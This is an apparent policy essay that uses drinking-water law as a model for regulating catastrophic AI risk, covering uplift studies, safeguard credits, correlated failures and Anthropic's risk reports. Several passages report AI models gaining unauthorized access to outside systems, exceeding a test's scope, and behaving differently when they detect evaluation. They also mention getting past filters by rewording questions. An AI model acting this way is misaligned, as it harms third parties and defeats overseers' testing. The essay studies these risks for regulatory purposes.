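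EPA based its drinking water limit for ethylbenzene, a solvent found in gasoline, on a study in which rats received it five days a week for about six months. An average of 97 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight did no visible harm, but three times as much damaged the animals' livers and kidneys. EPA divided 97 by 1,000 to get a reference dose of about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and people, ten for unusually sensitive people, and ten because six months is much shorter than a lifetime. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two liters of water a day, that corresponds to 0.1 × 70 ÷ 2, or 3.5 milligrams per liter. EPA assumed that water accounts for 20 percent of exposure, so it set the health goal at 0.7 milligrams per liter. Suppliers can reach that level and laboratories can measure it, so EPA set the enforceable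 limit at 0.7 too.

EPA's thousandfold allowance is crude, but it shows that the agency can regulate a chemical without knowing precisely how harmful it is. It would be unfair to demand more precision from an AI regulator. However, EPA applied its allowance to a measured dose, and AI has no such starting point. Counting a model's answers wouldn't measure its danger, because one answer could do more harm than a billion others.

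The specimen law wouldn't need the formula to set its goal, because the goal is zero. But the regulator would still need some measurement to decide how close to zero developers can feasibly get, and to prove that a developer had fallen short.

### What capability evaluations measure

Capability evaluations are the easiest evidence to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. That is worrying, but an attacker also needs materials and manual skill, which the test does not measure.

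A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and relied partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

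METR's time horizons avoid some of this trouble by expressing ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR (2026) warned that people overstate the precision of these figures, and that a time horizon is not how long a model can work alone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

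A regulator can be fairly confident about how fast models are improving but much less confident about where a given model stands, and an enforceable limit depends on where the model stands. If a model's estimated horizon is 10 hours but the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 23, a legal threshold of 12 hours would invite a lawsuit every time a model came near it. EPA refused to enforce a PFOA limit below 4.0 parts per trillion because of a much smaller disagreement among laboratories.

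### What uplift studies have found

An uplift study comes closer to dose-response data because it compares people who have a model with people who don't. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet averaged 25 percent on the graders' scale, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent.

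*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found an even larger effect. Novices who used AI models to answer biology questions at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who used only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The effect was much weaker in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only about four of the novices with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) of those with the internet alone. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that models raised the chance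 of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

Of the three trials, this one gives the best evidence about real attacks because participants had to do the physical work themselves. It doesn't show that the models were harmless, because with so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling in the number who finish. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". He added that the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

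A regulator who relied on the computer study would conclude that models make a novice about four times as capable, while one who relied on the laboratory trial would find no clear effect. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use rats to predict harm to people, but they can check their allowance for species differences against the many chemicals for which they have data on both. Nobody can check how well a proxy task predicts an AI-assisted biological attack, because that would require data from actual attacks.

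The regulator couldn't calculate the risk from an uplift figure alone, even an exact one. If the yearly chance of a successful attack without AI is 1 in 1,000, a factor of 1.4 adds 4 in 10,000. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the same factor adds only 4 in a million. The study measures the factor, but the regulator also needs the starting probability and the number of people who would attempt an attack.

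### Nine models of cyberattack risk

Researchers have tried to fill in those missing numbers with quantitative risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: how many groups carry out this kind of attack, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

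Suppose 100 groups each launch 20 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by a quarter, the damage rises to about $244 million, because the increases multiply. Errors multiply too, so if the estimate of each factor is twice the true value, the estimated total is 16 times the true value.

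To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if a model could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. The human experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack, because it required 50 estimates from each person, along with ranges and reasons. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the figures for implausible values.

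In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher risk with the AI available in October 2025 than without it, with the largest increase in phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI reduces those risks. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers somewhat, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which excluded the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average.

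The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. By the end of the calculation, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with each other, and one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

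Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is worthwhile because critics can see which factor they dispute. That is true, and a regulator could use such a model to find where better data would help most, but not to set a limit when the answer might change tenfold depending on which expert is consulted.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to filters. The developer first estimates how much time novices would need to cause harm without the model, and how many would be willing to spend it. The developer then uses safeguard tests to estimate how much time they would need with the protected model. If a filter makes an attack slow enough that few people would persist, the model adds little risk. The tests can supply the times, but the developer has to guess how long people intent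 on mass murder would keep trying.

Cybercrime is also relatively easy to measure. Criminals attack companies every day, so analysts have at least some incidents to start from, even though attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

### Loss of control has no historical record

No AI model has caused a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control, so analysts have only smaller incidents to study. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without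 the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in its records, then discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case as serious.

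Half a billion transcripts without a catastrophe do not rule out several catastrophes a year. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule puts its probability below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For half a billion transcripts, that limit is about 1 in 160 million per transcript, so a company that produced a billion transcripts a year could be within it and still expect about six catastrophes a year. By the same rule, a regulator would need 15,000 years without a catastrophe to be confident that the yearly chance was below the British figure of 1 in 5,000, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

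Near misses can help estimate risk even when disasters are rare. When a pump fails, nuclear engineers can use a diagram of possible failures to work out what else would have had to go wrong before the core melted. Nobody has a comparable diagram for a model that breaks into a server, so nobody can say how many more failures would have turned the incidents of 2026 into a catastrophe.

Developers and evaluators therefore rely on structured judgment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the case for its models' safety into claims and rates them in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model has broadly harmful aims its developer doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four lines of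 evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. The report rates the danger "unlikely" on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they could justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. They may not be, because a model that could deceive its testers might have done so in several of the assessments.

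*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

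The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review's reasoning matters more to a regulator than its conclusion. If the risk is low because the models are weak, that conclusion will stop holding as they improve. And if the method might give a rating of "low" even if the danger had grown, a regulator can't use it for enforcement.

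### How water law handles germs

The regulator can still act, because water law already prescribes treatment for hazards that suppliers can't feasibly measure. The most developed example is EPA's 1989 rule for water from rivers and lakes. It sets health goals of zero for viruses and for *Giardia*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhea, but no numeric limit for either at the tap. Instead, suppliers must remove or kill 99.9 percent of *Giardia* cysts, the hardy form in which the parasite travels, and 99.99 percent of viruses.

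A supplier adds up credits for each barrier the water passes through. Well-run conventional filters earn credit for removing about 99.7 percent of *Giardia*, which leaves 0.32 percent. The disinfectant must then kill about 68 percent of the remainder to bring the total down to 0.1 percent of the original amount. For viruses, the filters earn credit for removing 99 percent, and the disinfectant must inactivate 99 percent of the rest. The supplier looks up the disinfection credit in EPA's tables, using the disinfectant's concentration, its contact time with the water, and conditions such as temperature.

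EPA chose these percentages to meet a target of no more than about one *Giardia* infection a year for every 10,000 people. In the 1950s, a researcher fed counted numbers of cysts to volunteers, and a curve fitted to the results puts the chance of infection from one cyst at about 2 percent. Suppose a river contains one cyst in every 100 liters. Removing 99.9 percent of the cysts leaves one in every 100,000 liters. Someone who drinks two liters a day, or 730 liters a year, then has a 0.7 percent chance of swallowing a cyst in a year. The yearly chance of infection is therefore about 1.5 in 10,000, which is close to the target. Rivers with more cysts need more treatment to meet it.

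The same arithmetic explains why EPA didn't set a limit at the tap. To meet the target, drinking water could contain no more than about seven cysts in a million liters, and no supplier could routinely search that much water. But the tap was the only place where the hazard couldn't be measured. EPA could still measure the germs in the river, how well the filters worked, and the effect of swallowing a cyst.

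### Credits for AI safeguards

Parts of this system would transfer well. The specimen law already requires several layers of protection against biological weapons, and a regulator could give each layer a credit based on a test. EPA does this with some cartridge filters for *Cryptosporidium*. The manufacturer tests a full-size filter with either the parasite or a harmless particle that is at least as hard to remove. EPA then reduces the result tenfold for safety, so a single filter that lets through 1 particle in 1,000 gets credit as if it let through 1 in 100. An AI regulator could have outside testers attack a misuse filter with questions that resemble dangerous ones, and discount the result in the same way.

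Water suppliers must also keep checking that a barrier works, so they continuously measure the cloudiness of filtered water and monitor the disinfectant. AI developers need similar checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in one of the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The discovery led the company to raise its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. If it had sent a few test questions through every part of the system each day, it might have found the gap within a week. A regulator could require such checks without knowing the probability of an attack.

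The credits would be much less reliable because a person can keep rewording a question, whereas a cyst reaches a filter only once. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the developer monitors use and closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, unless the attacker opens another account.

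A credit for chlorine can last for decades, but a credit for an AI filter should expire within months because attackers share their methods. It should expire immediately if someone publishes a way around the filter.

### Two barriers that each stop 99 percent

Multiplying credits is safe only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose a misuse filter and an account monitor each miss 1 percent of dangerous attempts when tested separately. The table shows two possible outcomes for 10,000 attempts.

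| Outcome | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the attempt | 9,801 | 9,830 |
| Only the filter catches it | 99 | 70 |
| Only the monitor catches it | 99 | 70 |
| Both miss it | 1 | 30 |

In both columns, each barrier misses exactly 100 of 10,000 attempts. In the first column, the failures are independent, so the monitor catches 99 of the 100 attempts that get past the filter, and one succeeds. In the second, the attempts that get past the filter tend to come from skilled people who disguise their purpose, and the same disguise fools the monitor in 30 of the 100 cases, so 30 attempts succeed.

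The general formula, for two barriers that each miss a share *p* with a correlation of *r* between their failures, is:

share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.01, a correlation of only 0.29 produces the thirtyfold increase. If the correlation were 1, the second barrier would add no protection.

AI safeguards seem likely to fail together. A developer might train its filter and its monitor on the same examples, or build both from the same model, and a thief who copies the model can remove both. Water treatment has the same problem. In the Milwaukee outbreak, *Cryptosporidium* got through the filters. The chlorine behind them, which works on most germs, hardly affects this parasite, so the city in effect had only one barrier against it. About 400,000 people fell ill, although the water met the federal standards of the time.

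The remedy is to test the barriers together and give credit for the combined result. This takes many more attempts. By the statistical rule above, a regulator would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes to be confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 get through. Automated attackers could make that many attempts, but they may miss disguises that a determined human would invent.

### When the test changes the result

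Test results may also mislead regulators if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was concerned that this awareness weakened the evidence from alignment tests. Anthropic lists the same problem as a limitation in its August report, conceding that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

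Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. The deception lasted for years, until investigators caught it by measuring exhaust on the open road. The equivalent for AI is to study records of real use, but a developer can't wait to see whether a model will attempt something catastrophic once it has the opportunity.

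The bias can also run the other way. In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that treats its environment as simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid. So a regulator can't simply apply a safety factor to the result of an alignment test, because the regulator doesn't know whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

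A misuse filter is usually a separate, simpler system with no apparent reason to hide its weaknesses, so a challenge test can fairly measure how it performs against the attacks that testers try. Credits for measures against loss of control, such as alignment training, would be much harder to defend.

In any case, the percentages would not be based on measured risk. EPA could require 99.9 percent removal of *Giardia* because it could use the volunteers' infections to calculate how many people would fall ill at 99 percent and at 99.99 percent. If an AI regulator required safeguards to stop 99.9 percent of dangerous attempts, it couldn't say whether the remaining 0.1 percent would cause a pandemic every ten years or every million years. It would have to base the figure on what the best safeguards can achieve and raise it when they improve.

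## What an unenforceable zero goal would do

If a regulator can't tell how much risk the best safeguards leave, the goal becomes the only part of the specimen law that addresses how much risk is acceptable. The specimen sets the goal at zero because water law often does, but the reasons for choosing zero differ between the two.

### Where zero comes from

In water law, a goal of zero must be supported by scientific evidence. Chloroform, which forms when chlorine reacts with organic matter in water, causes tumors in laboratory animals. In 1998 EPA set its health goal for chloroform at zero, although the agency's scientific review had concluded that very small doses were probably harmless. Chemical manufacturers sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court threw out the goal because the Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to use the best available science. EPA later set the goal at 70 parts per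 billion.

Nobody could bring that kind of challenge to a zero goal for AI. Perhaps no one knows how much expert help is safe to give a would-be attacker, but that justifies caution rather than any particular number. A legislature that chose zero over one in a million would be making the value judgment that no chance of mass death is acceptable as an aim. Many people would agree, since most of those in danger never consented to the risk, but no experiment could support or refute that judgment.

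Zero also means something different for a probability than for an amount of a contaminant. A chemist can remove PFOA from a town's water until no instrument detects any, and the town can still use the water. But there is always some chance that someone will misuse a model with enough biological knowledge to help a vaccine researcher, so a developer can reach zero only by having no such model. Even that wouldn't bring the total risk of a pandemic to zero, because people can start one without AI, and the missing model might have helped to stop it.

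The statute's definition of a health goal suggests an alternative, because it refers to "known or anticipated" harm and a margin of safety without mentioning probability. An AI law could set a goal that models leave no known or anticipated route to catastrophe, with a margin of safety. The regulator would keep a list of routes, such as a novice using the model to make a known pathogen, or a thief copying the model and stripping out its filters. A developer would meet the goal for a route by showing that the model lacks the necessary ability or that safeguards block the route. To provide a margin, the safeguards might have to hold against attackers with more skill and time than anyone expects.

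A simple translation model could meet this goal today, but a frontier model that could help with biological weapons could not, because the UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards on every system it has tested. The regulator could at least identify which ways around the safeguards still worked, which is more useful than announcing that the risk is above zero.

The weakness of this goal is that it covers only the routes to catastrophe on a list. Anthropic, for example, assesses eight routes by which a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage, including poisoning the training data of its successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and deals with each has shown little about the dangers it didn't think of. A goal based on "known" routes could also reward a developer for not looking for new ones. The regulator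 would therefore have to control the list and pay outsiders to add to it.

### What a goal adds to a duty, and what it might cost

A separate goal keeps cost out of the definition of safety. EPA's goal for PFOA is zero, and its limit is 4.0 parts per trillion. If the agency had been allowed to consider measurement and cost when it set the goal, it would presumably have chosen 4.0 for both, and readers of the rule would not have known that 4.0 was a compromise. AI developers are also tempted to call a model safe when they mean it is as safe as they can currently make it.

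The goal also determines when the duty ends. The limit for PFHxS is the same as its goal, 10 parts per trillion, so EPA can't set a lower limit even if a better filter becomes available. With a goal of zero, the duty to improve lasts as long as something better is feasible. That keeps pressure on developers but makes it harder to decide when a rich company has hired enough reviewers. Under a goal based on routes, a developer that had closed every listed route with the required margin would be finished until the list grew.

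Water law makes public the gap between the goal and what is in the water. Each year, a community water system must send its customers a report listing the goal, the limit and the amount it found for each regulated contaminant it detected. A customer might learn that the goal for arsenic is zero, the limit is 10 parts per billion and her water contains 6. An AI developer has no comparable measurement of catastrophic risk, so it would have to describe the gap in words, by explaining which routes to catastrophe are open and which safeguards would close them.

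Critics can fairly reply that most people won't read the explanation. People may hear that the law aims at zero catastrophic risk and assume that any model on the market has achieved it. Officials can also keep an ambitious goal while weakening the legal duty that accompanies it. For example, EPA's proposal to give suppliers two more years to meet the PFOA limit would leave the goal at zero.

The more serious legal danger is that someone will use the goal to argue for a ban on frontier models. Only the absence of these models would bring the risk to zero, so an opponent of AI could ask a court to read every ambiguous phrase in the law, including "other means", as supporting a ban. Legislators should debate a ban directly if they want one, but they might have voted for the goal believing it would have no legal effect.

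### The Clean Water Act's missed deadline

The Clean Water Act of 1972 set a national goal of eliminating the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. The country missed the deadline by a wide margin, but Congress has never removed the goal. The federal permit program for discharging pollution is still called the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System.

But Congress did connect the goal to a duty. Limits based on the best available technology must make "reasonable further progress" toward eliminating discharges, and EPA must ban a discharge altogether if it finds that elimination is technologically and economically achievable. EPA has done this for some industries. Since 1979, for example, it has barred most onshore oil and gas wells from discharging wastewater into rivers. Missing the deadline didn't discredit the rest of the law, since industrial discharges still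 fell steeply.

But the goal didn't make EPA keep tightening its limits, and many of them are now decades old. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project reported that about half of the river miles states had assessed were too polluted for at least one of their intended uses. The goal also did nothing to close the law's gap for farm runoff.

Copying the rule about achievable elimination into an AI law would be a mistake, even if the drafter wanted the goal to influence the duty. A factory can sometimes eliminate its discharges and keep making its product, but the surest way to eliminate a model's risk is to withhold the model. The AI law would have to state that the goal guides the choice of safeguards and doesn't authorize the regulator to prohibit a model.

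### Sweden's Vision Zero

The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997. Its long-term aim is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. The policy assumes people will always make mistakes and makes road designers responsible for ensuring those mistakes don't kill anyone. Engineers therefore design roads around what a human body can survive. Where cars may hit pedestrians, they should travel no faster than about 30 kilometers per hour, and faster roads need barriers to prevent head-on collisions.

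Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020. Sweden missed its first interim target, which was to halve deaths to 270 by 2007, when 471 people died. It met a later target of 220 deaths in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic, but deaths had risen to 229 by 2023. A small part of the decline is due to Sweden leaving suicides out of the figures since 2010.

The goal itself probably made a modest contribution. From 1997 to 2019, traffic deaths fell by 59 percent in Sweden and by 51 percent in Great Britain, which had no national zero goal. Los Angeles adopted Sweden's Vision Zero goal in 2015 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2025, but it had nothing like Sweden's program of rebuilding roads. Fewer than 200 people died on its streets in 2015, and more than 300 died in 2023.

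Some critics thought it irrational to pursue a goal nobody expects to achieve. In *Vision Zero – Is it Irrational?* (2007), Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson found this charge unconvincing. They judged the goal by whether it is precise enough to guide action, whether people can check their progress, whether they can at least get closer to it, and whether it motivates them to try. A goal can meet all four criteria without being fully attainable.

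The economist Rune Elvik raised a different objection in a 1999 article, *Can Injury Prevention Efforts Go Too Far?* He argued that a country that spent whatever it took to eliminate road deaths would have less left for preventing other deaths, so total mortality could rise. This objection applies only to a zero goal that someone pursues regardless of cost. The specimen law's feasibility duty should prevent that, provided that "cost" includes patients' longer waits for a treatment.

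Zero catastrophic risk passes some of the four tests. Developers can get closer to it, as Amodei implies when he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster whatever its builders do. It might also motivate their staff. But progress toward it would be hard to check. Sweden counts its road deaths every year, so everyone could see that it had missed its 2007 target. An AI regulator would count zero catastrophes in almost every year, whether the risk was rising or falling. Even if the yearly risk were 1 in 100, there would be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and officials could present that record as success.

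The goal based on routes is easier to check. The regulator could report that developers had closed two routes this year and that a new model had opened another. The count would be crude, because one open route may be far more dangerous than five others, but it could at least reveal setbacks before a disaster.

### When another law borrows the goal

A goal without penalties can become enforceable later. Water suppliers did not have to meet the health goals for drinking water. But in 1986 Congress amended the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of hazardous waste sites, to require cleanups to meet those goals wherever they were "relevant and appropriate". A company cleaning up groundwater could then be legally required to meet them.

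Under EPA's 1990 cleanup rule, a cleanup may have to meet the health goal if that goal is above zero. If the goal is zero, the cleanup only has to meet the enforceable limit, because nobody can measure true zero and a cleanup standard has to be attainable. Several states challenged this exception for zero goals, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1993.

As a result, the most ambitious goals have the least legal force. Thallium, a toxic metal, has a health goal of 0.5 parts per billion and an enforceable limit of 2, so a company cleaning it up may have to reach a quarter of the level allowed for a water supplier. But a company cleaning up PFOA, which has a goal of zero, only has to meet the supplier's limit.

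Something similar could happen to a federal AI safety goal if a state refused to buy any model that failed to meet it. The state could buy no frontier model under a goal of zero, unless a court disregarded the goal as EPA had. If the goal were instead a list of routes, the state could exclude models that left a particular route open and buy the others.

The legal scholar John Dwyer described a related problem in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). Legislators can win credit by voting for a law that promises complete safety, and an agency then discovers that it can't carry out the law as written. The agency stalls or quietly reinterprets the text, and no elected official has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dwyer's main example was the toxic air pollution rule that Congress replaced the same year.

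The water-law design avoids the worst of this, because EPA can obey the Act without ever reaching zero. But legislators would still be tempted to vote for zero catastrophic risk and let the regulator define "feasible" and "cost", the two words that would determine nearly everything developers had to do. Voters could judge how serious the legislature was by whether the law also specified minimum safeguards and funded inspectors.

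### Anthropic's recommendations and its commitments

Anthropic adopted a voluntary version of this design in February 2026. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separated what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone.

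Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that the federal government had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards were more than any company could build alone. The research organization RAND, for instance, had described its highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought this would defeat their purpose. EPA has the same reason not to set its PFOA goal at 4.0 parts per trillion.

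Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. For each of four dangerous capabilities, it lists the company's plans beside its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do. The recommendations don't set a goal of zero. Under most of them, a developer would have to make a strong argument that its models won't make a particular kind of catastrophe significantly more likely, which is closer to the goal based on routes.

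The two columns differ most for models that could automate AI research. The recommendation is to protect such models against thieves backed by the most capable states and against the developer's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze complete records of its AI development, and improve its testing.

The company also sets itself public goals that it may miss without breaking the policy. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with reward programs it had run from April to September. Rosencrantz and his colleagues would probably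 have approved of this goal because it was precise and the company could check whether it had met it. Two goals that Anthropic (2026) reported achieving in April were less demanding, namely to launch the security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention.

Anthropic promised that its risk reports would address any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations. The first report, in February, found no gap. The table compares its findings with what became known later.

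| Capability | February 2026 report | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Threshold reached, recommendation met | The company found that its filters had not covered some contractors' chats |
| Helping experts make new weapons | Threshold not reached | The company narrowed the threshold in May |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Threshold reached, recommendation met | The company raised its risk rating in August |
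| Automating AI research | Threshold not reached | The company declared the threshold met in November, based on expected models |

The first row shows the limits of self-assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the eleven-month gap in the filters lasted until April 2026. Anthropic had therefore reported meeting its own recommendation while one of its main safeguards was partly switched off. The danger may have been small, because contractors are a far smaller group than the public. But a company can't disclose a gap it hasn't noticed. A water supplier's customers don't have to rely on the supplier to find problems, because the state can test the water too.

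Anthropic's August report still disclosed an internal model that was apparently stronger than any the company had released, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi was initially skeptical of the company's reports but now values them because Anthropic published alarming information that it could have withheld.

Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and a gap can appear only after a model has reached one. A water supplier can't change a health goal, though EPA can revise it when the science changes. In February, the threshold for new weapons was the ability to "significantly help" a team, such as one backed by experts. Since May, it has been the ability to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording may describe the main danger better, but a model could now give a team substantial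 help without triggering the recommendation.

On the same hazard, Anthropic said in the February report that it doubted it could reduce the risk from new weapons to a very low level without blocking so much useful biology that society would be worse off. A separate goal is supposed to encourage such admissions. Under its old policy, the company might have felt pressure to redefine "very low". Because the goal and the commitment were now separate, it could say openly that reaching the goal might do more harm than good, and critics could dispute that.

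Automated research is the harder test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day before Anthropic declared this threshold met, the company judged in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns the company's rate of progress, while the earlier judgment concerns a single model.

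The difference could matter for the next risk report, which is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's six-month maximum. The report should discuss whether Anthropic meets its recommendations for automated research. But the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that the company believes has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic decides that its overall progress has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, it could publish its first account of the gap without a required review. The trust that helps oversee the company could still request one. It didn't for the August report, although METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.
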